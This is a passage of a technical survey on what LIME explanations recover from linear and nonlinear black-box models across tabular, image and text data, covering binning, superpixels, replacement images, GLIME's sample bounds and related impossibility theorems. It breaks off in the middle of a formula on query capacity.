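Garreau and von Luxburg therefore advise large bandwidths and find the default satisfactory. A large bandwidth avoids the region where signs flip, but the explanation then reflects the model's behavior over the whole table. In the example above, the large-bandwidth coefficient is stable but has the wrong sign for the instance.

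### Correlated, categorical and dropped features

LIME draws each feature separately, which is harmless for a linear black box because the same formula applies at every combination of values. A nonlinear model may behave unpredictably at combinations that were absent from its training data. Suppose, as an extreme case, that two columns of the table are identical. With four bins each, the rows occupy 4 of the 16 cells, and LIME draws three quarters of its samples from the other 12. With ten identical columns, only one sample in 262,144 falls in a cell that contains any rows.

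Two models can then agree on every realistic input and still get different explanations. For the models $f(x) = x_1$ and $f(x) = x_2$, this difference is not misleading, because each chart correctly names the feature that the formula uses. But a developer could build a model that uses a forbidden variable on realistic rows and a harmless rule everywhere else, and LIME's averages would mostly reflect the harmless rule.

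*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025; also titled *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*) uses this kind of construction against *interventional SHAP*, the common form of SHAP that ignores correlations when it fills in missing features. Its data lie on the diagonal of a square. Changing a piecewise constant model off the diagonal changes its SHAP values but none of its predictions on the data.

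Sampling realistic combinations of features would fix this, but LIME could then give non-zero coefficients to features the model doesn't use. Those coefficients are zero now because LIME draws features independently. If the samples preserved the correlation between height and weight, LIME could give weight a non-zero coefficient even for a model that used only height, because people in the top weight bin tend to be tall.

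The theorem assumes continuous features, but its reasoning extends to categorical ones. The package draws each category in proportion to its frequency in the training table and sets $z_j = 1$ when the category matches the instance's. The draws are still independent, so $\beta_j$ is still a difference of two averages. For a model that adds a fixed amount for each category, $\beta_j$ equals the amount for the instance's category minus the average amount for the other categories, weighted by their frequency.

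Suppose a price model adds 0 for city A, 10 for B and 20 for C, and the cities make up 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the table. For a flat in B, LIME gives the city a coefficient of $10 - (0.5 \cdot 0 + 0.2 \cdot 20)/0.7 = 4.3$. The sign depends on the cities' shares of the table. If A and C swapped shares, the coefficient would be −4.3, with no change to the model.

Feature selection leaves the limits of the remaining coefficients unchanged for any $f$, but it may drop features that matter through interactions. A feature that acts mainly this way, as both features do in $x_1x_2$, may have a small coefficient and add little to the fit, so LIME may omit it from the chart when the table has more than ten columns.

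### Forcing the surrogate through the prediction

For a linear black box, LIME's surrogate misses the instance's prediction only because of variation within bins. A nonlinear black box adds another source of error. The rectangle example is constant within each cell, yet the surrogate's limit at $(9, 9)$ is 0.53, while the black box returns 1. The surrogate adds one term for each of the two features, so it cannot reproduce a function that equals 1 only when both features meet their conditions.

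Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) rule out this error by design. They turn every feature into a yes-or-no condition coded as +1 or −1, then look for a vector of weights $w$ with at most $k$ non-zero entries that satisfies $w \cdot \xi = f(\xi)$, an equation they call *anchoring*. In their illustration, a loan model sets an interest rate of 8 per cent. The applicant's low debt contributes −3 points and a short credit history contributes +11, which add up to exactly 8.

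The aim is to find an anchored vector with a low *fidelity error*, the average squared difference between $w \cdot z$ and $f(z)$ over random inputs $z$ near the instance. The main concern, however, is the *relevance error*, which measures how far the black box's output strays from $f(\xi)$ on inputs for which $w \cdot z$ is the same as for the instance. Minimising it directly is intractable for neural networks. But if the probability of an input is multiplied by $e^{-\sigma}$ for each condition that differs from the instance's, the relevance error is at most $(1 + e^{-\sigma})^k$ times the fidelity error. For $k = 5$, this factor is 32 when all inputs are equally likely ($\sigma = 0$) and about 1.9 when $\sigma = 2$.

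In their experiments on classification and regression, LIME stayed within the limit on the number of features but systematically failed to match $f(\xi)$. Its fidelity error was sometimes lower than that of their two algorithms, which they attribute to LIME not having to match the prediction. Their algorithms had lower relevance errors than LIME throughout, whether they varied the number of features, the locality or the number of samples.

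The comparison somewhat favours their methods, since they satisfy anchoring by construction and relevance is the quantity they are designed to reduce. Anchoring is also a weak condition by itself. It ensures that the explanation matches the prediction at $\xi$, but not that the individual weights are correct. Many vectors satisfy $w \cdot \xi = f(\xi)$, including one that assigns the whole prediction to a single irrelevant feature.

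### Do the impossibility results cover LIME?

Three theoretical papers prove that explanations of complex models can fail badly: *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024), and the paper by Günther and colleagues. Their theorems apply to LIME less directly than a quick reading may suggest.

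| | Explanation methods | Models on which they fail | Is LIME covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Günther and colleagues | Gradients and counterfactuals; interventional SHAP and anchors | All differentiable functions for the first pair; decision trees of any depth for the second | Mentioned as an approximate gradient, without a theorem of its own |
| Bilodeau and colleagues | Methods that are both *complete* and *linear*, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients | Classes rich enough to contain many piecewise linear functions, such as ReLU networks | No |
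| Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg | Any pair of a region and a simple classifier for it | Binary classifiers, when the regions are small | Only under a loose interpretation |

Günther and colleagues call an explanation *informative* if it narrows down what the black box could be. They start with all functions in some class that agree with $f$ at the instance and keep only those that would have received the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining set has a lower Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how well a set of functions can fit random labels, than the original set.

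The gradient at one point identifies a linear function completely, but it is uninformative about differentiable functions in general, because functions with the same gradient at that point can differ arbitrarily elsewhere. Even adding tiny, steep ripples to a linear function can make the gradient uninformative. Gradients are informative about functions whose gradients are bounded and change slowly, and about polynomials of limited degree with bounded coefficients. SHAP is informative about trees of limited depth.

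By this definition, LIME's limit is informative about a linear black box. If no $v_j$ is zero, the coefficients and the prediction $f(\xi)$ together determine every $a_j$ and $b$. The negative result for gradients does not carry over to default Tabular LIME, because LIME's coefficients are averages over the whole table and cannot be derived from the gradient at $\xi$. The proof for SHAP comes closer to applying. A tree of unlimited depth can fit any finite set of points with leaves too small to affect an average, and use the rest of its range to produce the required explanation. The same construction should work for LIME unless the coefficients are already as extreme as they can be, though this is an inference and not one of the paper's theorems.

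They also show that, when gradients are bounded, a gradient explanation becomes informative if its provider guarantees that it changes slowly around the instance. This result does not carry over to binned LIME, because its explanation is constant within a cell for every black box, so its stability does not rule out any of them.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg ask whether outsiders can check explanations they do not trust. An auditor sees a random sample of people, with the model's decision and the explanation for each, but cannot query the model. To estimate how often the explanations misrepresent the model, the auditor needs roughly $1/\lambda$ people in the worst case, where $\lambda$ is the smallest share of the population that falls in any explanation's region. The proof uses boxes on which the explanation predicts a single class.

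Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg write that LIME "can be construed" as giving a region and a linear classifier, while SHAP does not fit their definition. If LIME's region is the instance's cell, $\lambda$ is about one in a million for ten independent features with four bins each. But the package reports no region, and by default it gives weight to points across the whole table. The result also does not apply to people who run LIME themselves, since they can query the model and measure the surrogate's error directly.

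Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for rich model classes, complete and linear attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at telling users how the output changes when a feature changes near the instance. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, as Shapley values do. It is *linear* if, for an additive model, each feature's attribution comes from that feature's own term. LIME's limit is linear in this sense but is not complete, even for a linear black box.

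Bilodeau and colleagues class LIME as a local approximation, a type of method whose failures they consider well understood, and distinguish it from methods such as SHAP that also depend on inputs far from the instance. Han and colleagues, however, treat LIME, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients all as local approximations. With its default settings, Tabular LIME also depends heavily on distant inputs, and the examples above show the same false inferences that Bilodeau and colleagues warn about, with a negative bar for a feature that raises the output and a bar near zero for a feature that matters.

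Their alternative is to decide on the exact question and then query the model repeatedly to answer it. For $f(x) = x_1(x_2 - 2)$ at $(1, 9)$, a user who wants to know whether a slightly higher $x_1$ would raise the output can set $x_1$ to 0.9 and then to 1.1. The model returns 6.3 and 7.7, so the output rises with $x_1$ near this point. Default LIME gets this direction wrong even with unlimited samples.

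## What does LIME recover from a linear model of images?

LIME recovers one number for each patch of an image when the model is linear. The number is how much the model's output changes when the patch's original pixels are put back in place of their replacement. These numbers are easier to recover than tabular coefficients because a linear model leaves no noise in the fit. But each number sums the contributions of all the pixels in its patch, so LIME cannot recover the coefficients of individual pixels.

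### From an image to zeros and ones

A 224 × 224 colour image consists of 150,528 numbers, one for each of the three colour channels at every pixel. A chart with that many bars would be unreadable, and changing one pixel rarely affects a network's prediction much. LIME therefore works with *superpixels*, connected patches of similar pixels. By default, it finds them with quickshift, which treats each pixel as a point with three colour coordinates and two position coordinates, and groups nearby points.

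*What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) gives the first theoretical analysis of this version of LIME. In the paper's experiments on photographs, quickshift produced about 60 patches per image on average.

LIME next prepares a *replacement image*, which supplies the pixels for any patch it removes. By default, this image fills each patch with the patch's mean colour, but the user can instead choose one colour, such as black, for the whole image. For each perturbed sample, LIME tosses a fair coin for each patch to decide whether to keep it ($z_k = 1$) or replace it ($z_k = 0$). It then passes the resulting image to the black box and records the output, usually the probability of one class.

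A sample's weight depends on the share $r$ of patches that it keeps:

$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{r})^2}{2\nu^2}\right).$$

The expression $1 - \sqrt r$ is the cosine distance between $z$ and a row of ones. At the default bandwidth of 0.25, the full image has weight 1, a sample with half of the patches has weight 0.50, and a sample with a quarter of them has weight 0.14. LIME then fits a weighted linear regression with a ridge penalty of 1, as it does for tables. It usually highlights the five patches with the largest positive coefficients.

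| | Default Tabular LIME | Image LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Feature in the surrogate | one column of the table | a patch, often of several hundred pixels |
| Meaning of 1 | the value lies in the instance's bin | the patch keeps its own pixels |
| What LIME passes to the model for a 1 | a random value from that bin | the original pixels |
| What LIME passes to the model for a 0 | a random value from another bin | fixed pixels from the replacement image |
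| Chance of a 1 | one in four | one in two |
| Samples | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Training data | needed for the bins | not needed |

The absence of random values matters most for a linear model, because the zeros and ones now determine every pixel of the perturbed image.

### No noise left in the fit

Let $D$ be the number of values in the image, $J_k$ the set of values in patch $k$, and $\bar\xi$ the replacement image. A linear black box has the form

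$$f(x) = \sum_{u=1}^{D} a_u x_u + b.$$

For a value $u$ in patch $k$, the perturbed image contains $x_u = \bar\xi_u + z_k(\xi_u - \bar\xi_u)$. This equals $\xi_u$ when LIME keeps the patch and $\bar\xi_u$ when it doesn't. Substituting it into the model and collecting the terms of each patch gives

$$f(x) = f(\bar\xi) + \sum_{k=1}^{d} z_k \beta_k, \qquad \beta_k = \sum_{u \in J_k} a_u\,(\xi_u - \bar\xi_u).$$

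So a model that is linear in the pixels is also linear in the zeros and ones. A surrogate with intercept $f(\bar\xi)$ and coefficients $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_d$ fits every sample exactly. As with unbinned tables, it is the only surrogate that does so once the samples determine all $d + 1$ unknowns. With 60 patches, 61 random samples are almost certainly enough.

Garreau and Mardaoui prove that these sums are LIME's limit for a linear model at any bandwidth. Without the penalty, however, every finite run with enough samples returns the same sums. The default penalty shrinks them by roughly one per cent with 60 patches and 1,000 samples.

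Unlike a binned surrogate, this one also matches the prediction it explains, because the intercept and all the coefficients add up to $f(\xi)$.

A grey image with eight pixels in four patches illustrates this. Pixel values range from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the linear model has no constant term.

| Patch | Pixel values | Model coefficients | Score, black replacement | Score, mean colour | Score, white replacement |
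|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.8 | 5, −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.6, 0.6 | 10, 20 | 18 | 0 | −12 |
| C | 0.2, 0.4 | 4, 8 | 4 | 0.4 | −8 |
| D | 0, 0 | 15, 15 | 0 | 0 | −30 |

The model returns 22 for the full image. It returns 22 when patch A is replaced with black, 4 when B is, 18 when C is and 22 when D is. These five queries are enough to determine the scores, which are 0 for A, 18 for B, 4 for C and 0 for D.

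### What the sums hide

Patch A scores zero because the score only measures the effect of changing both pixels together, and their coefficients cancel. Coefficients of 500 and −500 would give the same score. But the model does use these pixels. Darkening the first by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.5, or by 50 with the larger coefficients.

Patch D is already black, so replacing it with black changes nothing, and its score would be zero whatever the coefficients. Garreau and Mardaoui produced this case with a handwritten digit and a linear model whose coefficients grew towards the lower right corner. LIME gave an all-black patch in that corner a score of zero, as their formula predicted, although the model's coefficients were high there.

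These cases are common. A linear model of a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,529 unknowns, including the constant. With 60 patches, LIME's coefficients and intercept give only 61 equations, which leaves at least 150,468 dimensions of models with exactly the same explanation. Using a few hundred patches would lower that number only slightly.

A user can divide out Tabular LIME's scale factors, but can't recover individual pixel coefficients from the sum that gives a patch its score. The score doesn't determine the size or sign of a pixel's coefficient, or whether it is zero. The scores also don't rank patches by the typical size of their coefficients, since a large patch with many small coefficients can score higher than a small patch with a few large ones.

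In principle, LIME could treat each of the 150,528 numbers as its own patch. Each score would then be $a_u(\xi_u - \bar\xi_u)$, and the user could divide by the known difference to recover $a_u$. This would take at least 150,529 queries and would still fail wherever a number equals its replacement.

### Compared with what?

The last three columns of the table show explanations of the same prediction by the same model. With black replacement, patch B is the most important, but with mean colour its score is zero. With white, no patch has a positive score, so LIME's usual display of positive patches would highlight nothing. The scores are all calculated correctly, and they differ because the image is compared with a different alternative in each column.

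The package's default, mean colour, has a peculiar effect on linear models. Within a patch, the differences from the mean add up to zero, so subtracting the patch's average coefficient $\bar a_k$ from every $a_u$ leaves the score unchanged:

$$\beta_k = \sum_{u \in J_k} (a_u - \bar a_k)(\xi_u - \bar\xi_u).$$

For a grey image, this is the number of pixels in the patch times the covariance between their coefficients and their values. For a colour image, the same holds for each channel separately. LIME therefore measures how the coefficients vary with the pixel values inside the patch and ignores the patch's average brightness. If the black box returns the average brightness of the image, all its coefficients are equal, so default LIME gives every patch of every image a score of zero.

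Quickshift makes this worse because it puts pixels of similar colour into the same patch. Their differences from the mean then tend to be small, so the scores of a linear model tend to be small too. Garreau and Mardaoui mention that, for black boxes in general, a patch can be important for the prediction and still score near zero if its replacement looks much like the original.

### The theorem for other image models

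Their main theorem covers any black box whose outputs stay between $-M$ and $M$. With a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a failure rate $\eta$ as for tables, LIME without a penalty comes that close to its limit once

$$n \geq K \max(M, M^2)\,\frac{d^7 e^{4/\nu^2}}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{8d}{\eta},$$

where $K$ is a constant. The proof bounds how much the matrix inversion can magnify the error in the regression's averages. A linear black box needs nowhere near this many samples.

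The limit is more complicated for images than for tables because the cosine weight doesn't split into one factor per feature. This makes the weighted zeros and ones slightly correlated, and the formula for one patch's coefficient involves the averages for all the others. As a result, the coefficient of a patch the model ignores may have a nonzero limit when the model combines other patches nonlinearly.

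At very large bandwidths, the weights become equal and the formula simplifies to

$$\beta_k = 2\big(\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid z_k = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f(x)]\big).$$

This is the average output with the patch minus the average output without it. The tabular formula gives the same expression for $p = 2$ bins, which makes sense because a patch has two equally likely states.

Garreau and Mardaoui apply their formula to a *shape detector*, which returns 1 if every pixel of a fixed shape is brighter than some threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose the image contains the shape and LIME replaces the patches it removes with black. If the shape lies within one patch, that patch gets a coefficient of 1 and all others get 0. If the shape extends over $m$ patches, the detector returns 1 only when LIME keeps all of them. The probability of this is $1/2^{m-1}$ when patch $k$ is kept and 0 when it is removed, so each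 of the $m$ patches gets a coefficient of about $1/2^{m-1}$.

Five runs of LIME for each shape, on a handwritten digit with 1,000 samples per run, gave coefficients that agreed with the formula. The patches share the importance equally, as the paper says, but the total shrinks from 1 for two patches to 0.31 for five. If even a small part of the shape falls in a second patch, the coefficient of the first is halved.

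The default replacement can hide the shape. If a white stroke fills a patch, the patch's mean colour is also white, so the detector returns 1 whether LIME keeps the patch or replaces it. The coefficient then falls from 1 to 0.

### A link to gradients

The linear formula also suggests approximating LIME for smooth networks by summing *integrated gradients* over each patch. This explanation method averages the model's gradient along a straight line between a reference image and the image to explain, then multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between the two images at that pixel. For a linear model, the gradient at pixel $u$ is $a_u$ everywhere, so the sum over a patch is exactly LIME's score.

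For a nonlinear network, Garreau and Mardaoui replaced $a_u$ with the averaged gradient and checked whether the patch sums still resembled LIME's coefficients. In 2021 they compared the five highest-scoring patches from each method on 1,000 small photographs and 1,000 larger ones. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of patches on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

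| Black box | Images | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Network with one hidden layer | 32 × 32 | 0.99 |
| Convolutional network, 12 layers | 32 × 32 | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2 | 299 × 299 | 0.43 |
| DenseNet121 | 299 × 299 | 0.42 |
| InceptionV3 | 299 × 299 | 0.35 |

Random lists would overlap by about 0.05 on the larger photographs. An index of 0.35 means the methods shared at most about 2.6 of the five patches on average. The linear approximation is therefore somewhat useful for large networks, but it is far from a substitute for running LIME. The coefficients differed considerably even where the lists agreed.

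The approximation took 20 gradient evaluations per image, compared with 1,000 queries for LIME. But it requires access to gradients and fails for models such as random forests, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. The comparison also doesn't establish which explanation is better when the two differ.

### Words instead of patches

Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, had already proved a similar theorem for documents. Text LIME deletes every occurrence of randomly chosen words, and the surrogate's input has a 1 for each distinct word that remains. As with images, the surrogate's coefficients settle near a fixed vector if the black-box model is bounded.

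For text, the result for linear models is less exact than for images. The analysis assumes that the model receives TF-IDF values, which are high for words that are frequent in the document and rare in the wider collection. The software scales these values so that their squares add up to one. Deleting some words therefore raises the values of the rest, so a model that is linear in TF-IDF is no longer linear in the zeros and ones that record which words were kept.

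For a long document without dominant words and a very large bandwidth, Mardaoui and Garreau obtain

$$\beta_j \approx 1.36\, a_j\,\phi_j,$$

where $\phi_j$ is the TF-IDF value of word $j$ in the original document. All words share the factor 1.36, so LIME preserves the signs, the ranking and the ratios of the products $a_j\phi_j$. Each word is also an input of its own, so no coefficients vanish into a sum. Dividing by $1.36\,\phi_j$ gives the approximate coefficient of every word in the document.

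Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME 100 times with default settings on a document with 29 distinct words, and the coefficients matched the formula well. The match is partly luck. They get the factor of 1.36 by evaluating the effect of the rescaling at the average share of deleted words. Averaging the effect itself, for a long document with equally weighted words, gives a factor of 1.6 at very large bandwidths and about 1.31 at the default bandwidth of 0.25.

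### Better fillers, at a price

Single-colour replacements produce images unlike anything in a network's training data. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) greyed out random patches of 200 photographs to make 500 perturbed samples of each. The network classified about 20.5 per cent of these samples as a jigsaw puzzle, a maze or hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom). LIME's coefficients then partly describe how the network reacts to grey patches.

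They replaced the grey with the output of an *inpainter*, a generative model that fills a gap with plausible content based on its surroundings. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, this reduced the error in locating the main object from 28.05 to 26.55 per cent. They also deleted pixels in order, starting with the highest-scoring, and averaged the probability of the original class over the deletions. A good explanation should give a low average, and the inpainter reduced it from 0.136 to 0.117. Explanations also varied less between random seeds with the inpainter. On another test, which scores the most salient rectangle of the image, the two fillers did about equally well.

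However, using an inpainter removes the guarantee for linear models. Its fill for one gap depends on which other patches are missing, so the replacement is no longer a fixed image. The substitution $x_u = \bar\xi_u + z_k(\xi_u - \bar\xi_u)$ therefore fails, and the fit is no longer exact. The more realistic samples may well still be worth using for a deep network, since the exact fit never applied to it.

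### Drawing the patches differently

The same model and image can also produce very different explanations when only the patches change. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) reports an early test of this on a network that detects malaria parasites in blood cells. The test compared LIME's top patch with the area a person had marked as decisive on 85 images. The overlap, again a Jaccard index, was 0.52 with default quickshift, 0.89 with quickshift tuned to the task, 0.96 with the SLIC algorithm and 0.98 with Compact-Watershed.

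Much of this gain comes from tuning, since Schallner and colleagues adjusted every method except default quickshift to maximise the overlap. A high overlap also shows only that LIME highlights what a person considers relevant, which may not be what the network used.

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, varied the choice of patches separately from the other steps, testing more than 300 combinations of methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks. Their score is higher when hiding an explanation's top-ranked pixels lowers the prediction much more than hiding its bottom-ranked pixels. With thousands of random samples per image, LIME's regression scored 25.8 per cent on average, SHAP's version 24.0, and two simpler averaging formulas 25.6 each. The choice of segmentation affected the score significantly, but the choice of formula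 had little effect.

Scores also improved when Pihlgren and Främling faded each patch out smoothly and spread its score over nearby pixels. Each pixel's value in the resulting map is a weighted average of at most about 49 patch scores, so the map contains no more information about a linear model's pixel coefficients than the patch scores do.

The most recent evidence comes from scanned documents, where patches of similar colour rarely match the layout of the page. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) trained a network to sort scans into 16 types and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms. They compared superpixels with regular grids and with boxes that text-recognition software drew around the text. They blacked out removed regions and fitted the surrogate without a penalty.

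| Patches | Agreement between runs | $R^2$ of the surrogate | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

Agreement is the rank correlation between the explanations from repeated runs. Insertion measures the network's confidence as the most important regions are added back to a blank image, and higher is better. Deletion measures its confidence as these regions are removed from the image, and lower is better.

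If the black box were linear, $R^2$ would be 1 with any of these segmentations, as long as some patch had a non-zero score. Even with the text boxes, it is only 0.557, so the network's output is far from a sum of separate contributions from each region. The patch scores are therefore averages over combinations of visible regions, and what they measure depends on how those regions are drawn.

Telnoff and colleagues attribute the better results to patches that follow the structure of the document. The table supports this for insertion and deletion, where text boxes do best. It supports their claim about stability less well, because the most stable explanations come from a plain 4 × 4 grid that ignores the page's content. That grid has only 16 regions, and they find that agreement falls as the number of regions grows.

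The choice of patches can determine whether a user discovers a flaw in the model. Many scans in this collection carry identification codes that reveal the document's type, and networks learn to rely on the codes instead of the content. In a sample of 60 documents, LIME with text boxes as patches ranked the code first in 15. LIME with SLIC patches ranked it among the top five regions in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39.

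Telnoff and colleagues attribute this to SLIC merging the small code with the background, which they say dilutes its importance. In a linear model, the code's contribution would stay in the sum after merging, so it would not be diluted unless the background happened to offset it. Splitting the code is a more likely problem if the network needs the whole code. The network then resembles a shape detector, and if the code were spread over five patches, each would get a coefficient of only about 1/16.

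## Why does recovery become harder in high dimension?

More features mean more unknown coefficients to estimate. For a linear black box, this is the only obstacle that better settings cannot remove. The other obstacles come from LIME's ridge penalty, noise in the outputs, or interactions between features. They matter most for images, which contain far more numbers than a typical table row.

### One equation per query

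Each query to a linear black box gives one equation. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 values, so recovering a separate coefficient for each, plus the intercept, takes at least 150,529 queries. LIME makes 1,000 queries per image by default, and the linear models that match all 1,000 outputs form a space of at least 149,529 dimensions.

When many sets of coefficients fit the outputs, the regression still returns one, because a small ridge penalty picks the set with the smallest sum of squares. Suppose the 150,528 true scores all have the same size and random signs. A rough calculation for random masks shows that each score LIME reports would combine about 0.7 per cent of the true score with leakage from the other pixels about 12 times as large as that contribution. Only about 53 per cent of the signs would be right. Yet the surrogate would reproduce all 1,000 outputs almost perfectly,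 so its $R^2$ would be close to 1 despite these errors.

Grouping the pixels into about 60 patches avoids the problem, at the price of scores that each sum over a whole patch.

Far fewer queries are enough if most coefficients are zero. If only five of the 150,528 values matter, and they matter equally, ridge regression on 1,000 queries shrinks their scores to about 0.7 per cent of their true size. But so little leaks into the other scores that these five still rank highest. A lasso regression, which penalises absolute values instead of squares, can also recover the sizes of these five coefficients. The LIME package offers the lasso for selecting features, but its default final fit is a ridge regression.

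Even when the model is sparse, the number of queries needed to recover it still depends on $d$. Across 17 masks that switch pixel values on or off, each value follows one of $2^{17} = 131{,}072$ possible on-off patterns. An image with 150,528 pixel values must therefore have at least two that share a pattern, and no method can tell which of them the model uses. So recovering even a noiseless linear model with a single relevant pixel value requires at least 18 queries.

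### Weights that are almost zero

The weights affect LIME's fit to a linear black box only when the fit includes a ridge penalty. When there is a penalty and the weights are tiny, it outweighs the squared errors, and the fit sets every coefficient close to zero.

Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, trace the instability of image LIME to this effect. Their weight is

$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{\|\mathbf 1 - z\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

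where $\|\mathbf 1 - z\|^2$ is the number of removed patches and $\sigma$ is the bandwidth. (Their $\sigma^2$ corresponds to $2\nu^2$.) With 20 patches and $\sigma = 0.25$, a sample that removes half of them has a weight of about $10^{-70}$. One that removes a single patch still has a weight of only $10^{-7}$, and random masks with at most one patch missing come up about twice in 100,000 draws.

Their Theorem 4.1 states that LIME comes within $\varepsilon$ of its limit with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if the number of samples is at least of the order of

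$$\frac{d^9\, 2^{8d}\, e^{8/\sigma^2}}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{4d}{\delta}.$$

The theorem allows any penalty up to $n$. For 50 patches, the factor $2^{8d}$ alone is about $10^{120}$.

Their alternative, GLIME-Binomial, builds the weights into the sampling. It keeps each patch with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2})$ instead of one half, and gives every sample a weight of 1. A plain average over these samples has the same expectation as the weighted average over fair coin flips, once both are scaled to a total weight of 1. The two methods therefore share a limit, but the penalty now competes with errors of full weight. The corresponding requirement is

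$$\frac{d^5\, e^{4/\sigma^2}}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{4d}{\delta}.$$

Tan and colleagues conclude that LIME needs exponentially more samples than GLIME-Binomial. The theorems do not establish this, because both give sample sizes that are sufficient but not shown to be necessary. At $\sigma = 0.25$, even the smaller sample size contains the factor $e^{64}$, or about $6 \times 10^{27}$, although GLIME-Binomial gave stable explanations after 200 to 400 samples in the paper's experiments.

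The mechanism affects linear models too. The table uses the formula in the LIME code to show how much of a linear model's explanation remains under a penalty of 1, with 50 patches and 1,000 samples.

| Distance and bandwidth | Weight with half the patches removed | Share of the differences between patch scores that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine, $\nu = 0.25$ (package default) | 0.50 | about 99% |
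| Euclidean, $\nu = 1$ | 0.000004 | about 0.4% |
| Euclidean, $\nu = 0.25$ | $10^{-87}$ | practically none |

In the middle row, sampling as GLIME-Binomial does would preserve about 99.6 per cent of the differences instead of 0.4 per cent. A much smaller penalty would do the same, and ordinary linear regression would preserve all of the differences.

Tan and colleagues analyse the Euclidean distance, which they set explicitly for their experiments, according to their appendix. They combine it with a bandwidth of 0.25, which they describe as LIME's default for images. The package pairs that bandwidth with the cosine distance, which never exceeds 1, whereas removing 25 patches gives a Euclidean distance of 5. Their account of collapsing weights therefore does not apply to image LIME with the package's default settings.

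A user can still get similarities close to 0 by changing the distance without changing the bandwidth. Another implementation of LIME, from deel-ai, uses the Euclidean distance by default with a bandwidth of 45. According to its documentation, all similarities will be close to 0 unless the user adapts the bandwidth to the size of the input. Tabular LIME avoids the problem because its default bandwidth grows with $\sqrt d$.

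### What the GLIME experiments measured

Tan and colleagues ran LIME ten times, with different random seeds, on one ImageNet photograph from each of 100 classes. They kept the patches fixed and compared the 20 highest-scoring patches across runs. At $\sigma = 0.25$, these lists had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples, compared with about 0.2 for two random lists of 20 out of 60 patches. The surrogate's $R^2$ was close to zero, so its predictions were nearly constant.

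Collapsed weights explain both results. With such uneven weights, the sample that removes the fewest patches outweighs nearly all the others together, and the penalty shrinks that sample's contribution. The explanation then mostly reflects which patches were missing from that one sample. Dropping the weights made LIME clearly more stable at small bandwidths, while dropping the penalty helped only a little because the fit still depended on very few samples.

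GLIME-Binomial's agreement between runs appears much better, but how much better depends on the bandwidth. The keep probabilities below follow from the paper's formula.

| $\sigma$ | Probability of keeping a patch | Overlap, 128 samples | Overlap, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9999999 | 0.952 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.596 | 0.772 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.533 | 0.725 |
| 5 | 0.510 | 0.493 | 0.661 |

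The near-perfect overlap in the first row is hard to accept as evidence of good explanations. With 50 patches and 1,024 samples, the printed formula would leave every patch in place in every sample in more than 99 per cent of runs. A regression on identical images cannot estimate the patches' separate effects, so the overlap is meaningless unless the code draws samples differently from the formula.

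The last row is more relevant to ordinary image LIME. At $\sigma = 5$, the method removes almost half of the patches and weights all samples equally, which is close to what the package does with its default cosine weights. The overlap of 0.661 after 1,024 samples suggests that much instability remains even with equal weights. A linear black box would show none of this instability, so the network must be causing it.

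### How many bits does a query carry?

Even a perfect regression method cannot extract information that the queries do not contain. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, treat an explanation as a message and each masked query as one use of a noisy communication line. To name which $k$ of $d$ features matter, the message must carry $\log_2\binom dk$ bits, roughly $k\log_2(d/k)$. If one query conveys at most $C$ bits, then reliable recovery requires

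$$T > \frac{k\log_2(d/k)}{C}$$

queries. Their main theorem is a *strong converse*. If an explanation demands more bits per query than the line can carry, the probability of a wrong answer tends to one as the number of queries grows, whatever the method and even if it chooses each mask in the light of earlier outputs.

For five relevant features, the requirement grows slowly with $d$:

| | 50 patches | 150,528 pixel values |
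|---|---|---|
| Unknowns in a general linear model | 51 | 150,529 |
| $5\log_2(d/5)$, in bits | 16.6 | 74.4 |
| $\log_2\binom d5$, in bits | 21.0 | 79.1 |

At one bit per query, about 80 queries would satisfy the bound even for pixels. Multiplying the number of features by 3,000 multiplies the required number of queries by about four. If all coefficients can be nonzero, the bound becomes $T > (d/C)\log_2(B/\delta)$, where the coefficients lie between $-B$ and $B$ and the user wants them to a precision of $\delta$. With $B/\delta = 100$ and one bit per query, the bound is about 332 queries for the patches and a million for the pixels.

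The capacity $C$ depends on the noise. For a linear model with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ (no longer a bandwidth) and scores $\Phi$, a query with mask $z$ conveys at most

$$\frac12\log_2\left(1 + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(z^\top\Phi)}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

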